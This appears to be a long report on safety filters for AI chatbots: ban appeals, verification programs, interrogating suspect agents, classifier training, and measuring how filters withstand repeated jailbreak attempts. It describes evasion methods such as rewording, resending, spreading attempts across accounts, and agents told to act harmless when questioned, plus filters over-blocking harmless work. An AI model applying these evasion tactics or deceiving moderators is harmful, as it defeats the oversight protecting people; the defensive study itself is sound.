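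Judging by Anthropic's figures, about 3% of appeals against its account bans succeeded in each half of 2025. For the first half, Anthropic (2025) lists 690,000 banned accounts, 35,000 appeals and 1,000 overturned bans. For the second half, Anthropic (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans.

The share of all bans that were wrong could be much lower than the share overturned on appeal, or about the same, depending on how many of the people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned. If all of them deserved their bans, Anthropic made about 1,700 mistakes in the second half of 2025, or 0.1% of its bans. If they were innocent as often as those who appealed, it made about 47,000. Both estimates assume the reviewers decided every appeal correctly. The figures cover bans for any reason, not just for testing filters.

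In the first half of 2026, Anthropic issued 11.4 million bans and granted 42,000 appeals, or 3.7 overturned bans per 1,000, compared with 1.2 in the previous half-year. The increase could mean that the company made more mistakes, that more people appealed, or that reviewers corrected more of the mistakes.

An appeal is of little use if the reviewer just repeats the filter's decision. The recruiter suspected this had happened because OpenAI's rejection ruled out further appeals and used a sentence that other users had also received. The standard wording doesn't prove it, since a careful reviewer may also send a form letter. A rejection that addressed the résumés would have shown that someone had read the recruiter's explanation.

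Companies can also reduce the harm from a mistake while an appeal is pending. The researcher log4j lost access to the whole account for 11 days over a dispute about computer security. If OpenAI had restricted only security work, log4j could have kept using the account for everything else.

Flags that expire protect people the filter blocks occasionally, but they don't help a penetration tester whose ordinary work triggers it every day. The company needs some way to learn who she is and what she has permission to do.

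### Verified access for professionals

Anthropic offers this through its Cyber Verification Program, which it expanded in October 2026. Approved users get less restrictive cybersecurity filters on its Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access:

| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
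| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming security flaws | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

Individual applicants need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also supply their registration details and confirm that they use certain security measures, such as multi-factor authentication. For Red Team access, these measures include background checks, and applicants also need evidence of their work, such as a recognised accreditation for an established testing firm. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized access together with the US government.

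Some honest professionals can't qualify. A freelance penetration tester can get only Defense access, because Red Team access is for organisations. A small firm without an accreditation must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show recent work. These rules make it harder for an attacker to get access through a fake company, but they also exclude competent testers whose firms are too new.

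Verification can be a good second signal because its errors have different causes from the filter's. A security engineer's vocabulary may trigger the filter, but it doesn't affect whether she passes a passport check. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 innocent people flagged in the earlier example are professionals, and the company verifies all of them and none of the attackers. That leaves flags on 95 attackers and 100 innocent people, so about 49% of flags are correct instead of 9%. But a professional who refuses to hand over a passport now looks much more suspicious, although nothing about her has changed.

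A passport proves who someone is but not what they intend, and a thief could take over a verified account. To guard against such takeovers, Anthropic requires defense applicants to replace their API keys (the passwords that programs use to reach Claude) at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will no longer accept long-lived keys.

Anthropic also requires verified users to let it retain their data, so that it can catch any who turn out to be malicious. This is a serious drawback for a company with confidential code. Anthropic says organisations that already have an exemption from data retention for its Fable or Mythos models can keep it for internal work, although ./techtipsy complains that applicants forfeit any exemption.

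Applicants also have to trust another company with their documents. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that a contractor called Persona holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic doesn't copy the images, but it can view them, for instance when reviewing an appeal. Persona may also use the data to improve its fraud prevention.

Anthropic acknowledges that approved users may still be blocked from permitted work. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Even the two-day target is slow for someone responding to a break-in, so security teams are better off applying before they need access.

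The program shouldn't be the remedy for every false positive. Anthropic says that reviewing code and patching known flaws don't require verification. The product engineer's one-line fix seems to belong in that group, so the right response to a block there is to repair the filter. Testing whether a published exploit works against the engineer's own service, which ./techtipsy also wanted to do, is closer to the work the program covers.

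Approval for security work doesn't relax the biology filters. Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. Professionals need such a program, since the company acknowledged in August that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. But the five cases involving scientists suggest that biology users must still be monitored after they are verified.

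### Asking about intent

An easier way to get a second signal is to ask the user questions. Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Moderation by Interrogation*, tested this on AI agents, programs that act on their own under instructions from an operator. Their system, Bot-Mod, is for Moltbook, a social network where these agents post and comment. It tries to find agents whose posts look harmless but serve a hidden purpose, such as promoting a product or collecting passwords.

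Bot-Mod considers five possible intentions behind an agent's post, one honest and four malicious. It first estimates the probability of each from the post alone, then asks the agent up to three questions. One is about how the agent came to write the post, and another asks for details that someone could check. In the third, a technique from research on interviewing people, Bot-Mod confidently asserts that the agent has a hidden goal and invites it to correct the claim.

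After each answer, a language model calculates how likely that answer would be from an agent with each intention. Bot-Mod then updates its estimate:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(*β* × (*ℓ* − *μ*))

*ℓ* is the average log-probability of the answer's words if the agent had that intention, and *μ* is the average for typical answers to the same question. The constant *β*, here 15.4, sets how much weight each answer gets. If an answer scores 0.05 above average for hidden promotion and 0.05 below average for honest participation, the odds of hidden promotion over honest participation rise by a factor of about 4.7.

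In communities like those used to set up the system, Bot-Mod caught 67% of malicious agents and wrongly flagged 9.1% of honest ones. Judging the posts alone wrongly flagged only 6.6% of honest agents, but the published scores imply that it caught only about 53% of malicious ones. In unfamiliar communities, asking questions hardly changed the share of malicious agents caught, but it reduced the share of honest agents wrongly flagged from 12.2% to 7.0%.

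These rates are far too inaccurate for screening everyone. Among 1,000,000 users with 100 attackers, Bot-Mod would wrongly flag about 91,000 people. If it screened only the 1,095 users whom the earlier detector had flagged, it would flag about 64 attackers and 91 innocent people, so about 41% of its flags would be right. This assumes that its errors are independent of the detector's and that people answer like the agents in the test.

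The second assumption is doubtful. Al-Lawati and colleagues used synthetic agents, each with a fixed hidden instruction, and none of the five intentions was to test a filter. People can have mixed motives, change their minds or refuse to answer. They also write differently from language models, so an answer that Bot-Mod rates as unlikely may only mean that the person is angry or writing in a second language. An honest user who has just been wrongly blocked would probably not respond well to being confidently accused of having a hidden goal.

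One result still suggests that services that ask about a user's purpose can be misled by false answers. The researchers told the malicious agents to behave harmlessly if a moderator questioned them. The share caught by a language model that simply judged the answers fell from 64% to 53%. Bot-Mod's share rose from 67% to 71%, because the sudden claims of innocence didn't resemble the answers of honest participants.

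Asking for checkable details added almost nothing to Bot-Mod's accuracy, but Bot-Mod only scored how the answers were worded and didn't look up the links or discussions the agents named. A company that asks a penetration tester for her client's permission can contact the client. This is slower than scoring her answer, but it gives evidence that doesn't depend on how she writes.

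## Training a filter that people will probe

Checking a user's story takes time, and much of that work would be unnecessary if the filter hadn't wrongly blocked her. Better training can prevent many such mistakes. But developers usually train a classifier on examples that resemble the requests it will receive. People who probe a filter look for harmful requests that it fails to block and then send those, so the requests it receives no longer resemble the training examples.

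Suppose a filter misses 1% of harmful requests in testing and isn't changed after release. If users resend requests that have already got through, and these copies make up a fifth of the harmful requests the filter receives, it will miss 20.8% of all harmful requests (0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 1%).

Disguises have a similar effect. Kramár and colleagues' classifier missed disguised attacks about five times as often as short, direct ones. Dalvi and colleagues could prepare their spam filter for disguises because they could list everything the spammer was able to do, but nobody can list all the ways to word a request to a chatbot.

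### High scores for the wrong reasons

A filter can do almost perfectly in testing without having learned what makes a request harmful. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed this by training simple classifiers on the activations of seven open models, using public collections of harmful and harmless requests. The classifiers were at least 98.8% accurate on new requests from the same collections, but they caught only 0% to 43% of the requests in two unfamiliar collections of harmful requests.

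To find out what the classifiers had learned, the researchers kept the phrasing of harmful requests but made the content harmless, for example by replacing "bomb" with "bread" in a how-to question. The classifiers correctly passed only 8% to 37% of these requests. When the researchers reworded the harmless requests in two collections, the classifiers passed 83% to 100%. The classifiers had mostly learned to recognize the phrasing of harmful requests in their training data. They also reacted to alarming words, and wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process (that is, stop a running program).

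A filter like this blocks the programmer with the Python question and misses harmful requests phrased differently from its training examples. Wang and colleagues mainly tested classifiers that read only the activations in the model's last layer at the end of the prompt, so more elaborate designs may do better. But their results are a good reason to distrust any accuracy figure measured on examples from the same collection as the training data.

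### Training from written rules

Anthropic generates much of the training data for its filters from written rules, which lets it cover far more cases than a collection of past attacks would. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) introduced the method. Developers write a "constitution" that lists categories of harmful and permitted content, and a language model then writes example requests and answers for each category. The developers vary these examples automatically and add large pools of ordinary harmless text, which helps keep false positives down. To change what the filter blocks, the company edits the rules and generates new examples.

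The original system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues kept the training method, with rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but rearranged the classifiers to make the system cheaper and harder to beat. They compared four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
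|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| A small filter, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| An activation classifier, then a larger filter | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

In the last arrangement, the activation classifier can safely flag many harmless requests, because a flag alone doesn't block them. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger filter. For those exchanges, the final score was 0.55 times the activation classifier's score plus 0.45 times the larger filter's. Anthropic estimates that this adds about 1% to the computing required.

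The refusal rate comes from a month in which the system scored real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the results. It would have refused one request in 2,000. Some of those requests were presumably harmful, so the false positive rate was probably lower.

The evidence that the final system is more robust than the previous one is much weaker than the evidence for the fall in cost. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness, after 30 hours. At the rate they found weaknesses in the previous system, the same number of attempts would have produced 1.7, so the improvement may be luck. The previous system also did less well against experts outside the bounty programme, who found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools.

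### Pairs on either side of the limit

Even with written rules, the filter still has to learn exactly where the limit is. In the toy filter, suppose that every harmless training example lies below 0.3 and every harmful one above 0.9. Any threshold between 0.3 and 0.9 then gets a perfect score in training. Adding a harmless example at 0.48 and one to block at 0.52 narrows that range to between 0.48 and 0.52.

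The two requests in a good training pair share a subject and vocabulary and differ only in what makes one of them unacceptable. A question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix could be paired with a demand for detailed instructions for mixing them. Both mention chemicals, so the classifier has to learn to separate them by the level of detail. A company that wants a safety margin should place its pairs around the point where blocking should start, some way before requests become harmful. Cunningham and colleagues suggest generating examples aimed at the intended boundary as a next step.

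Two conversations can also form a pair, starting with the same harmless questions before one turns to weapons. If the training labels apply to whole conversations, the shared opening gets the label "harmful" in one and "harmless" in the other, so ordinary training pushes its score towards 50%.

Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by giving each position *t* in the text a different weight in training:

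*wₜ* = exp(*zₜ* / *τ*) / Σ exp(*zₛ* / *τ*), summed over every position *s*

*zₜ* is the classifier's raw score, averaged over the last 16 tokens (words or parts of words), and *τ* was 1. A passage with a score of 3 therefore counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4. In a harmful conversation, the classifier can keep scoring the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless conversation, any passage it confidently scores as harmful gets most of the weight, so training strongly discourages false alarms.

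With these changes and activations from every layer of the model, about 1.4% of known attacks succeeded in a test on roughly 7,000 exchanges. The testers who wrote them had not contributed to the training data. That is far better than Wang and colleagues' results on unfamiliar requests, although the two tests are not directly comparable. However, the activation classifier also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so it may still have been reacting partly to vocabulary.

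### The same verdict for the same meaning

Pairs teach a filter which differences matter, but it also has to learn to ignore differences in wording alone, since most blocked users try rewording. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, measured how often rewording changes the verdicts of six open filters, including two versions of Llama Guard 3. They had a language model rephrase each text, then used the same model to discard versions whose meaning had changed.

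One filter gave two polite refusals safety scores of 0.98 and 0.41. Depending on the filter, 36% to 75% of the texts it confidently rated unsafe had at least one rewording that it rated safe, while at most 0.8% of the texts it confidently rated safe had a rewording that it rated unsafe.

The researchers then trained each filter to give every version of a text the same score. For *n* versions with safety scores *pᵢ*, the training minimises the average distance from a shared target *p̂*:

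*L* = (1/*n*) Σ |*pᵢ* − *p̂*|

Using the average safety score as the target made the filters more consistent but less accurate, because it tended to push scores towards "safe". Pinneri and Louizos instead choose a low target when a few versions score as much safer than the rest. If four versions score 0.2, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.9, the average is 0.41, but their method aims for about 0.24 and treats the 0.9 as the mistake.

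This reduced the average rate of flipped verdicts by 45% to 81%, depending on the filter, and slightly improved accuracy for five of the six. It worked less well on unfamiliar styles such as legal jargon and pirate talk. The larger version of Llama Guard flipped less often on texts it had rated unsafe (37%, down from 58%) but more often on those it had rated safe (10%, up from 6%). The study rephrased models' answers rather than users' requests, and nobody was trying to beat the filters.

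In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to users' requests, though they trained the model itself instead of a separate filter. They collected harmful requests that the model refused when they were stated plainly but answered when misleading text was added. They then trained the model to respond to the altered requests as it had to the plain ones. On one test of Gemini 2.5 Flash, this cut the jailbreak success rate from 67.8% to 2.9%.

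The model also answered noticeably fewer harmless requests that look harmful, averaging 75.5% across two small tests. A gentler method, which matches the model's activations instead of its words, left that figure at 88.3% but let through 38.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 5.7% for matching words. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would solve the problem, but they didn't test this.

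A filter could learn in the same way, with its verdict on the plain request as the label for every variation. If the company later changed its rules, the labels on all the variations would update automatically. But mistakes would spread too. If the filter wrongly blocks a student's biology question, the student can sometimes get an answer by rewording it, and consistency training on that mistake would teach the filter to block the reworded versions as well. Developers therefore have to check the verdicts on plain requests before training. They also have to leave out variations that add relevant facts, or the filter may learn to ignore the pharmacist's explanation that she is checking a prescription.

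### Classifiers with different weaknesses

Training several classifiers can also help if they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining the activation classifier with a small separate classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers, even though the second pair took more compute to run. All of them were trained on the same kind of data, but the activation classifier's errors overlapped less with the others'.

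Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested whether a second classifier would catch 49 harmful inputs that an automated attack had got past a first. Llama Guard 3 flagged 37 of them, and another small classifier flagged 46. But the attack had targeted only the first classifier. In a separate experiment, an attacker with full access to two related classifiers got 11 of 20 prompts past both. Someone who probes a combined filter is looking for requests that get past every classifier in it, so the benefit of adding a second one will probably shrink as the search goes on.

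*Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (Hassan, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines nine small classifiers, each trained on a different collection of attacks. For each message, the system picks five of them at random and averages their scores. On collections that none of the classifiers had seen, it missed 34% of attacks and flagged 31% of harmless prompts. Google's ShieldGemma, a single larger filter, missed 43% of attacks but flagged only 7% of harmless prompts.

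At least 19% of the harmless prompts deliberately imitated jailbreaks, so false positives would be rarer in ordinary traffic. Even so, the combination is much too inaccurate to block messages on its own. Another drawback is that the five classifiers are chosen at random, so a user who resends a message may face a different set. Using all nine every time would prevent this and slightly improve the results, but it would take about 80% more computing.

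### Runs of attempts, including honest ones

All of this training treats each request separately, although probing takes many requests. Hassan and colleagues also tested their system on 2,400 conversations, without training it on any. The best version missed 16% of the attacks and flagged 51% of the harmless conversations. Judging each message separately and flagging the conversation if any message failed was worse, missing 18% of the attacks and flagging 60% of the harmless conversations. Under that rule, a filter that wrongly flags 10% of messages has a 52% chance of flagging a harmless conversation with seven messages.

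A stateful filter should therefore learn from whole runs of attempts, including the verdicts the user received. The choice of runs matters a great deal. If the training data contain 1,000 malicious runs of rewording and 50 honest ones, a classifier that calls every such run an attack is right 95% of the time, so training does little to teach it to tell the two apart. On a real service, where honest people vastly outnumber attackers, the same rule would nearly always be wrong.

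Companies can find honest runs in successful appeals and in users' reports of mistaken blocks. When a company corrects its filter, it can also search old blocked conversations for ones the new version allows, if its privacy rules permit. People should check a sample of these, because the new version makes mistakes too. Synthetic runs are easier to produce, but a language model playing a blocked student may be more patient and articulate than a real student.

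The honest and malicious runs should match in subject, length and number of blocks. In Albrethsen and colleagues' test, the attack conversations were longer than the harmless ones, and a classifier trained on such data could learn to flag conversations just for being long. The honest runs should also end in different ways, because some users give up, some add the missing context, and some get angry and send the same question repeatedly.

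An honest run of attempts and a malicious one may be identical for the first few messages. Cunningham and colleagues' weighting could help here too, by letting the filter treat the early attempts as harmless until something separates the two cases, such as a stated purpose that keeps changing.

### From a reported failure to a new filter

People will find failures in any filter, and the company can turn each one into training data. It first has to decide how urgent the failure is. Anthropic and other companies are drafting a scale that rates jailbreaks by how much more they let someone do than existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find.

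The developers then generate variants of the failure, because a filter trained on only the reported example may learn only its exact wording. They add harmless requests that resemble the variants, retrain the filter, and test it on variants they held back. They also need to retest it on older failures, because a retrained filter can stop catching old disguises, as Dalvi and colleagues' did. Finally, they run it on ordinary traffic to look for new false positives.

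Anthropic's June 2026 patch for Fable 5 shows how hard it is to pass that last check. In over 99% of cases, the new classifier blocks the technique that Amazon's researchers reported. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the answers aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. But the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic didn't say how many more requests the patch wrongly flags. If it wrongly flagged one more coding request in 1,000, a service with ten million such requests a day would interrupt 10,000 more each day. The 99% figure also applies only to the reported technique. Since weaker models could already produce the same results, the patch probably did more to restore confidence in Fable 5 than to prevent attacks.

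The August update, by contrast, narrowed the biology filter. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with a very broad filter because refining it first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Its staff then rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. They also checked that it would still generally catch professional research that could be used for good or harm. The update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, so questions about symptoms and lab results should now usually get through.

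Anthropic gave no figure for harmful requests that the new version misses, so outsiders can't tell whether it misses more than the first version did. Much of the improvement was also possible only because the first version was so broad. Still, the update suggests that a company with many patches should rewrite the filter's rules. Each patch teaches the filter one more thing to block, and the false positives compound. If ten patches each raise them by 2%, together they raise them by 22%. Rewriting the rules lets the company reconsider what it is trying to block.

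A filter with separate parts can be easier to repair. When Hassan and colleagues added one small classifier for a new type of attack and retrained the component that chooses between classifiers, their system's F1 score on that type rose from 0.70 to 0.92. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are right. A filter can get a high F1 score even if it flags too much. On the researchers' main test set, which was mostly attacks, flagging everything would have scored 0.886.

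Each new version of a filter also makes earlier outside tests less informative. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* calls any score measured with the classifiers "a moving target" because Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time.

### Noticing that requests have changed

Successful attackers don't report the failures they find, but the traffic itself may show that something has changed. Leong compares the filter's latest 100 scores with an earlier set from normal use. The comparison uses a standard measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

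*D* = max |*F*new(*x*) − *F*old(*x*)|, over every score *x*

*F*(*x*) is the share of messages that score *x* or less. If 90% of the earlier messages scored 0.2 or less but only 60% of the latest ones did, *D* is at least 0.3. The system raises an alarm when *D* exceeds a level rarely reached in trial runs on harmless messages.

Leong tested this on four filters and five kinds of change, in 800 runs. Each run had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a new and mostly harmful kind. The system detected the change in 86.8% of the runs without also raising an alarm on a matching stream of harmless prompts. With a window of 100 messages, detection took about 40 messages on average. The delay depended on both the filter and the change. For Llama Guard 3, the average ranged from 28 messages to 94.

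Traffic on a real service almost never goes from harmless to mostly harmful overnight. If attackers start sending one in every 1,000 messages, the underlying difference in *D* is at most 0.001, while chance alone typically produces a gap of about 0.12 between two sets of 100 scores. False alarms also became 5.4 times as common when ordinary traffic was more varied, unless Leong first recalibrated the system on similar traffic.

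The method is also weak against people who probe, because a successful disguise gets a low score and looks like normal traffic. Monitoring scores is more likely to reveal a change in what honest users ask about, or a wave of failed attempts, for example after someone publishes a jailbreak that the filter mostly catches. Either is worth investigating, but an alarm doesn't show that the filter has become less accurate, and Leong didn't test for that.

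Filters can also fail silently even when the requests don't change. Some filters are reasoning models, which work through a problem before giving a score. When Leong limited three of them to 16 tokens, none returned a valid score for any of 100 prompts. Software that fills in a default score when the answer is empty would hide this failure, so a company should count empty answers as errors.

### What a weaker filter cannot catch

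Even a perfectly trained filter can miss harmful prompts if it uses much less computing power than the model it protects. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that there can be models with harmful prompts that no much faster filter can tell from harmless ones. The proof assumes that some puzzles take a fixed amount of computing to solve, with no shortcuts, which cryptographers widely believe but haven't proved. Under similar assumptions, checking the model's answers can also fail, because a harmful answer may be so hard to recognise that even a filter with more computing power than the model would miss it.

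The theorem shows only that such models can exist. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the behavior of the model in their proof may be contrived, but they point out that attacks that once looked artificial have later caused real losses in computer security. They conclude that filters outside the model can't guarantee safety. The theorem doesn't establish how often real filters fail, so it isn't an argument against training them well.

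A two-stage filter with a cheap first stage saves money only because most requests never reach the expensive second stage. The second stage therefore never checks a harmful request that the first stage scores as harmless. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage of their earlier two-stage system to flag the vast majority of attacks in their test data. A company could also send a random sample of unflagged requests to a much stronger model for review. This would be too slow to stop an individual request, but it could reveal a kind of attack that the first stage always misses.

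The theorem only partly applies to filters that read activations, because they can use the results of the model's own computation. But the activations have to contain the information in a form that a simple classifier can use, and Wang and colleagues' classifiers mostly picked up phrasing instead. For requests that no practical filter can recognise, protection has to come from the model's own training and from what the company knows about the account.

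## Measuring how well a filter withstands repeated attempts

The usual way to test a filter is to send it a fixed list of harmful prompts, once each, and report the share it blocks. This block rate is a poor measure of how well the filter withstands a user who adapts. When the filter blocks a prompt, the tester moves on to the next one on the list, but a real user learns from the block and sends a new version. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 defenses and beat most of them over 90% of the time, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

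If a model's answers vary, users may get a harmful one just by repeating the same request. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model that had no separate filter. They found no harmful answers when they collected one per request, but when they collected 100 per request, using the same wording each time, a second model judged at least one answer harmful for half of the requests.

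Some rankings still measure only single attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* compares 54 models by their "chance of a break within one attempt". For GPT-6.2 Astra, that chance is 1.4% on chemical weapons. If every attempt had the same independent chance, someone with 50 attempts would succeed about half the time. But if 1.4% of requests always got through and the rest never did, repeating the same request 50 times would still leave the chance at 1.4%.

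### What counts as a success

Nguyen and colleagues also scored eight types of attack in three ways. One type succeeded 96% of the time when they counted every answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, but only 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. Many of the supposed successes were useless. On one model, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed just restated the request.

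Scoring errors also add up over many attempts. If the judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, it has a 63% chance of recording at least one false success in 100 harmless answers. People should therefore check the answers that decide the result.

Comparisons between attacks are fair only if each gets the same number of attempts. In one of the study's tests, one attack led another by 32 percentage points, but trailed it by 50 after the researchers changed how many answers each could collect and how one of the searches worked.

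### The chance of success after *N* attempts

The chance of getting at least one harmful answer within *N* attempts, reported for several values of *N*, is a better measure than the block rate. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this chance ASR@*N*, for "attack success rate". In the paper's tests on GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the 15th.

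The retry formula assumes that every request has the same chance of getting through, but Larsen found that retries worked quickly on some prompts and not at all on most. Feng and colleagues therefore give each request its own chance, drawn from a Beta distribution. This is a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *α* and *β*, and an average of *α*/(*α* + *β*). For large *N*, the share of requests that get through at least once is approximately

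ASR@*N* ≈ 1 − [Γ(*α* + *β*) / Γ(*β*)] × *N*^(−*α*)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. A small *α* means many requests have almost no chance of getting through, so extra attempts help less.

Suppose two filters each allow 1% of attempts on average, so a test with one attempt per request would rate them as equal. If every request has the same 1% chance with the first filter, 63% of requests get through at least once in 100 attempts, and nearly all do in 1,000. If the chance varies between requests with the second filter, following a beta distribution with *α* = 0.1 and *β* = 9.9, only a little over a fifth get through in 100 attempts, and 37% do in 1,000.

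Testers can also use the model to predict the results of a longer attack. Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The model treats attempts as independent, so someone who learns from each verdict may succeed more often than it predicts.

### Two filters over 100 attempts

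Suppose filter A wrongly allows 1% of harmful attempts, with an independent chance of error each time, and permits unlimited retries. Filter B wrongly allows 3% of harmful requests, but it always gives the same verdict on the same request and closes an account after five flags. Testing both on a fixed list of prompts would make A look three times as good.

| What the attacker does | Succeeds against A | Succeeds against B |
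|---|---|---|
| Tries once | 1% | 3% |
| Resends the same request, up to 100 times | 63% | 3% |
| Rewords it up to 100 times, and B recognises the same meaning | 63% | 3% |
| Rewords it with one account, and B judges each wording afresh | 63% | 14% |
| Rewords it up to 100 times with 20 accounts, and B judges each wording afresh | 63% | 95% |

B is much better against someone who resends the same request, because the first verdict applies to every repeat. Its advantage against rewording depends on whether it treats a new wording as the same request. If each wording has a separate 3% chance of success, an attacker who gets five attempts before losing the account succeeds about 14% of the time (1 − 0.97⁵). With seven accounts, the attacker gets 35 attempts and succeeds about 66% of the time, more often than with 100 attempts against A.

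Real filters probably fall between these cases, because rewording changed only some of the verdicts in Pinneri and Louizos's tests. To learn which row of the table applies, a company therefore has to test rewordings as well as repeats.

The table also assumes that A's errors are random. If A always let the same 1% of requests through and always blocked the rest, resending a blocked request would achieve nothing, and A would beat B in the first two rows.

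It also leaves out honest users. By the earlier estimate, about one in ten wrongly blocked questions leads to five blocks in a row. B would close those users' accounts, while A would let them keep trying.

### Effort, accounts and repairs

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. For a filter that people will probe, these measures would cover most of what matters:

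| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Chance of harmful success | Share of attackers who get a harmful answer within 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts |
| Attempts before the first success | Median over all attackers, including those who fail |
| Flagged attempts before the first success | Median number of attempts the company had a chance to notice |
| Accounts used up | Number the company closes before the first success |
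| Severity | How much the answer adds to what the attacker could already do |
| Time until repair | Time from the first success until the attack stops working |
| Honest users penalized | Share who lose access or have to wait because of a mistake |

Against filter A, the median attacker needs 69 attempts. Against filter B, if it evaluates each wording independently, the median is 23, but the attack is much easier to notice because the first 22 attempts set off flags and use up four accounts.

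Leaving out failed attackers makes a filter look weaker than it is, as in Lowd and Meek's spam experiments. Suppose ten attackers get 1,000 attempts each, and four succeed after 40, 90, 200 and 700 attempts. The median for those four is 145 attempts, but the median for all ten is more than 1,000.

Testers can also measure effort in hours or money. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time the UK's AI Security Institute needed to find a jailbreak rose from ten minutes to seven hours on some models within six months, although the institute still succeeded against every system. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what a reliable jailbreak would cost an attacker. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and $24 for Grok's weakest subject. The testers found no universal jailbreak of Claude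 Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000. A price is easier than a block rate to compare with an attacker's budget, but it will fall if someone publishes the jailbreak.

The time until repair should be counted from the first successful attempt, because the company may not hear about it for a long time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that outside researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks. In the Amazon case, 18 days passed between the US government's order and Anthropic's announcement of a better classifier, but the researchers had found the jailbreak before the order.

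### When no tester succeeds

A result of "0% successful" sounds more certain than it is. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the highest chance of success per attempt that fits the result, at 95% confidence, is

*p*max = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After 100 failed attempts, the chance of getting past the filter could still be almost 3% per attempt, which would give someone with 100 more attempts a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To rule out a chance above 5% over 100 attempts, testers would need about 5,800 failed attempts in a row.

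Testers can get a more precise estimate if they already have results for similar requests. In Feng and colleagues' model, if a request gets through *k* times in *n* attempts, the updated distribution for its success rate is Beta(*α* + *k*, *β* + *n* − *k*), which works even when *k* is zero. After 100 failures, the next 100 attempts have a 50% chance of at least one success if every success rate was assumed equally likely at the start (*α* = *β* = 1). With *α* = 0.1 and *β* = 9.9, the chance is only 6%. Testers should always report the starting assumption because it affects the result so much.

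Attempts to get past a filter are rarely independent. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites 198,000 attempts in which Anthropic's testers found no universal jailbreak of its new classifiers but did find one high-risk weakness. If the attempts were independent, the chance of finding a universal jailbreak would be at most about one in 66,000 per attempt. But each tester probably sent many variations of the same idea.

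Counting testers instead of attempts is more cautious. If 20 testers of similar skill all fail, up to 14% of such testers might still succeed with the same time and tools. A good report would give that figure along with the hours the testers spent, the number of attempts they made and the methods they tried.

Neither figure covers methods not yet invented. According to CNAS, the UK's AI Security Institute developed its automated search in February 2026, a month after Anthropic's result. In April, the institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

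### How serious a success is

A successful jailbreak might produce a textbook exercise or a working attack on a power grid. The scale that Anthropic and other companies are drafting is meant to tell such cases apart in cybersecurity. The version that Anthropic published in July 2026, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), has four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. Answers that greatly speed up an expert's work, with severe consequences if misused, get the top score.
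- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or tasks it works for. A jailbreak that works on only one software flaw scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
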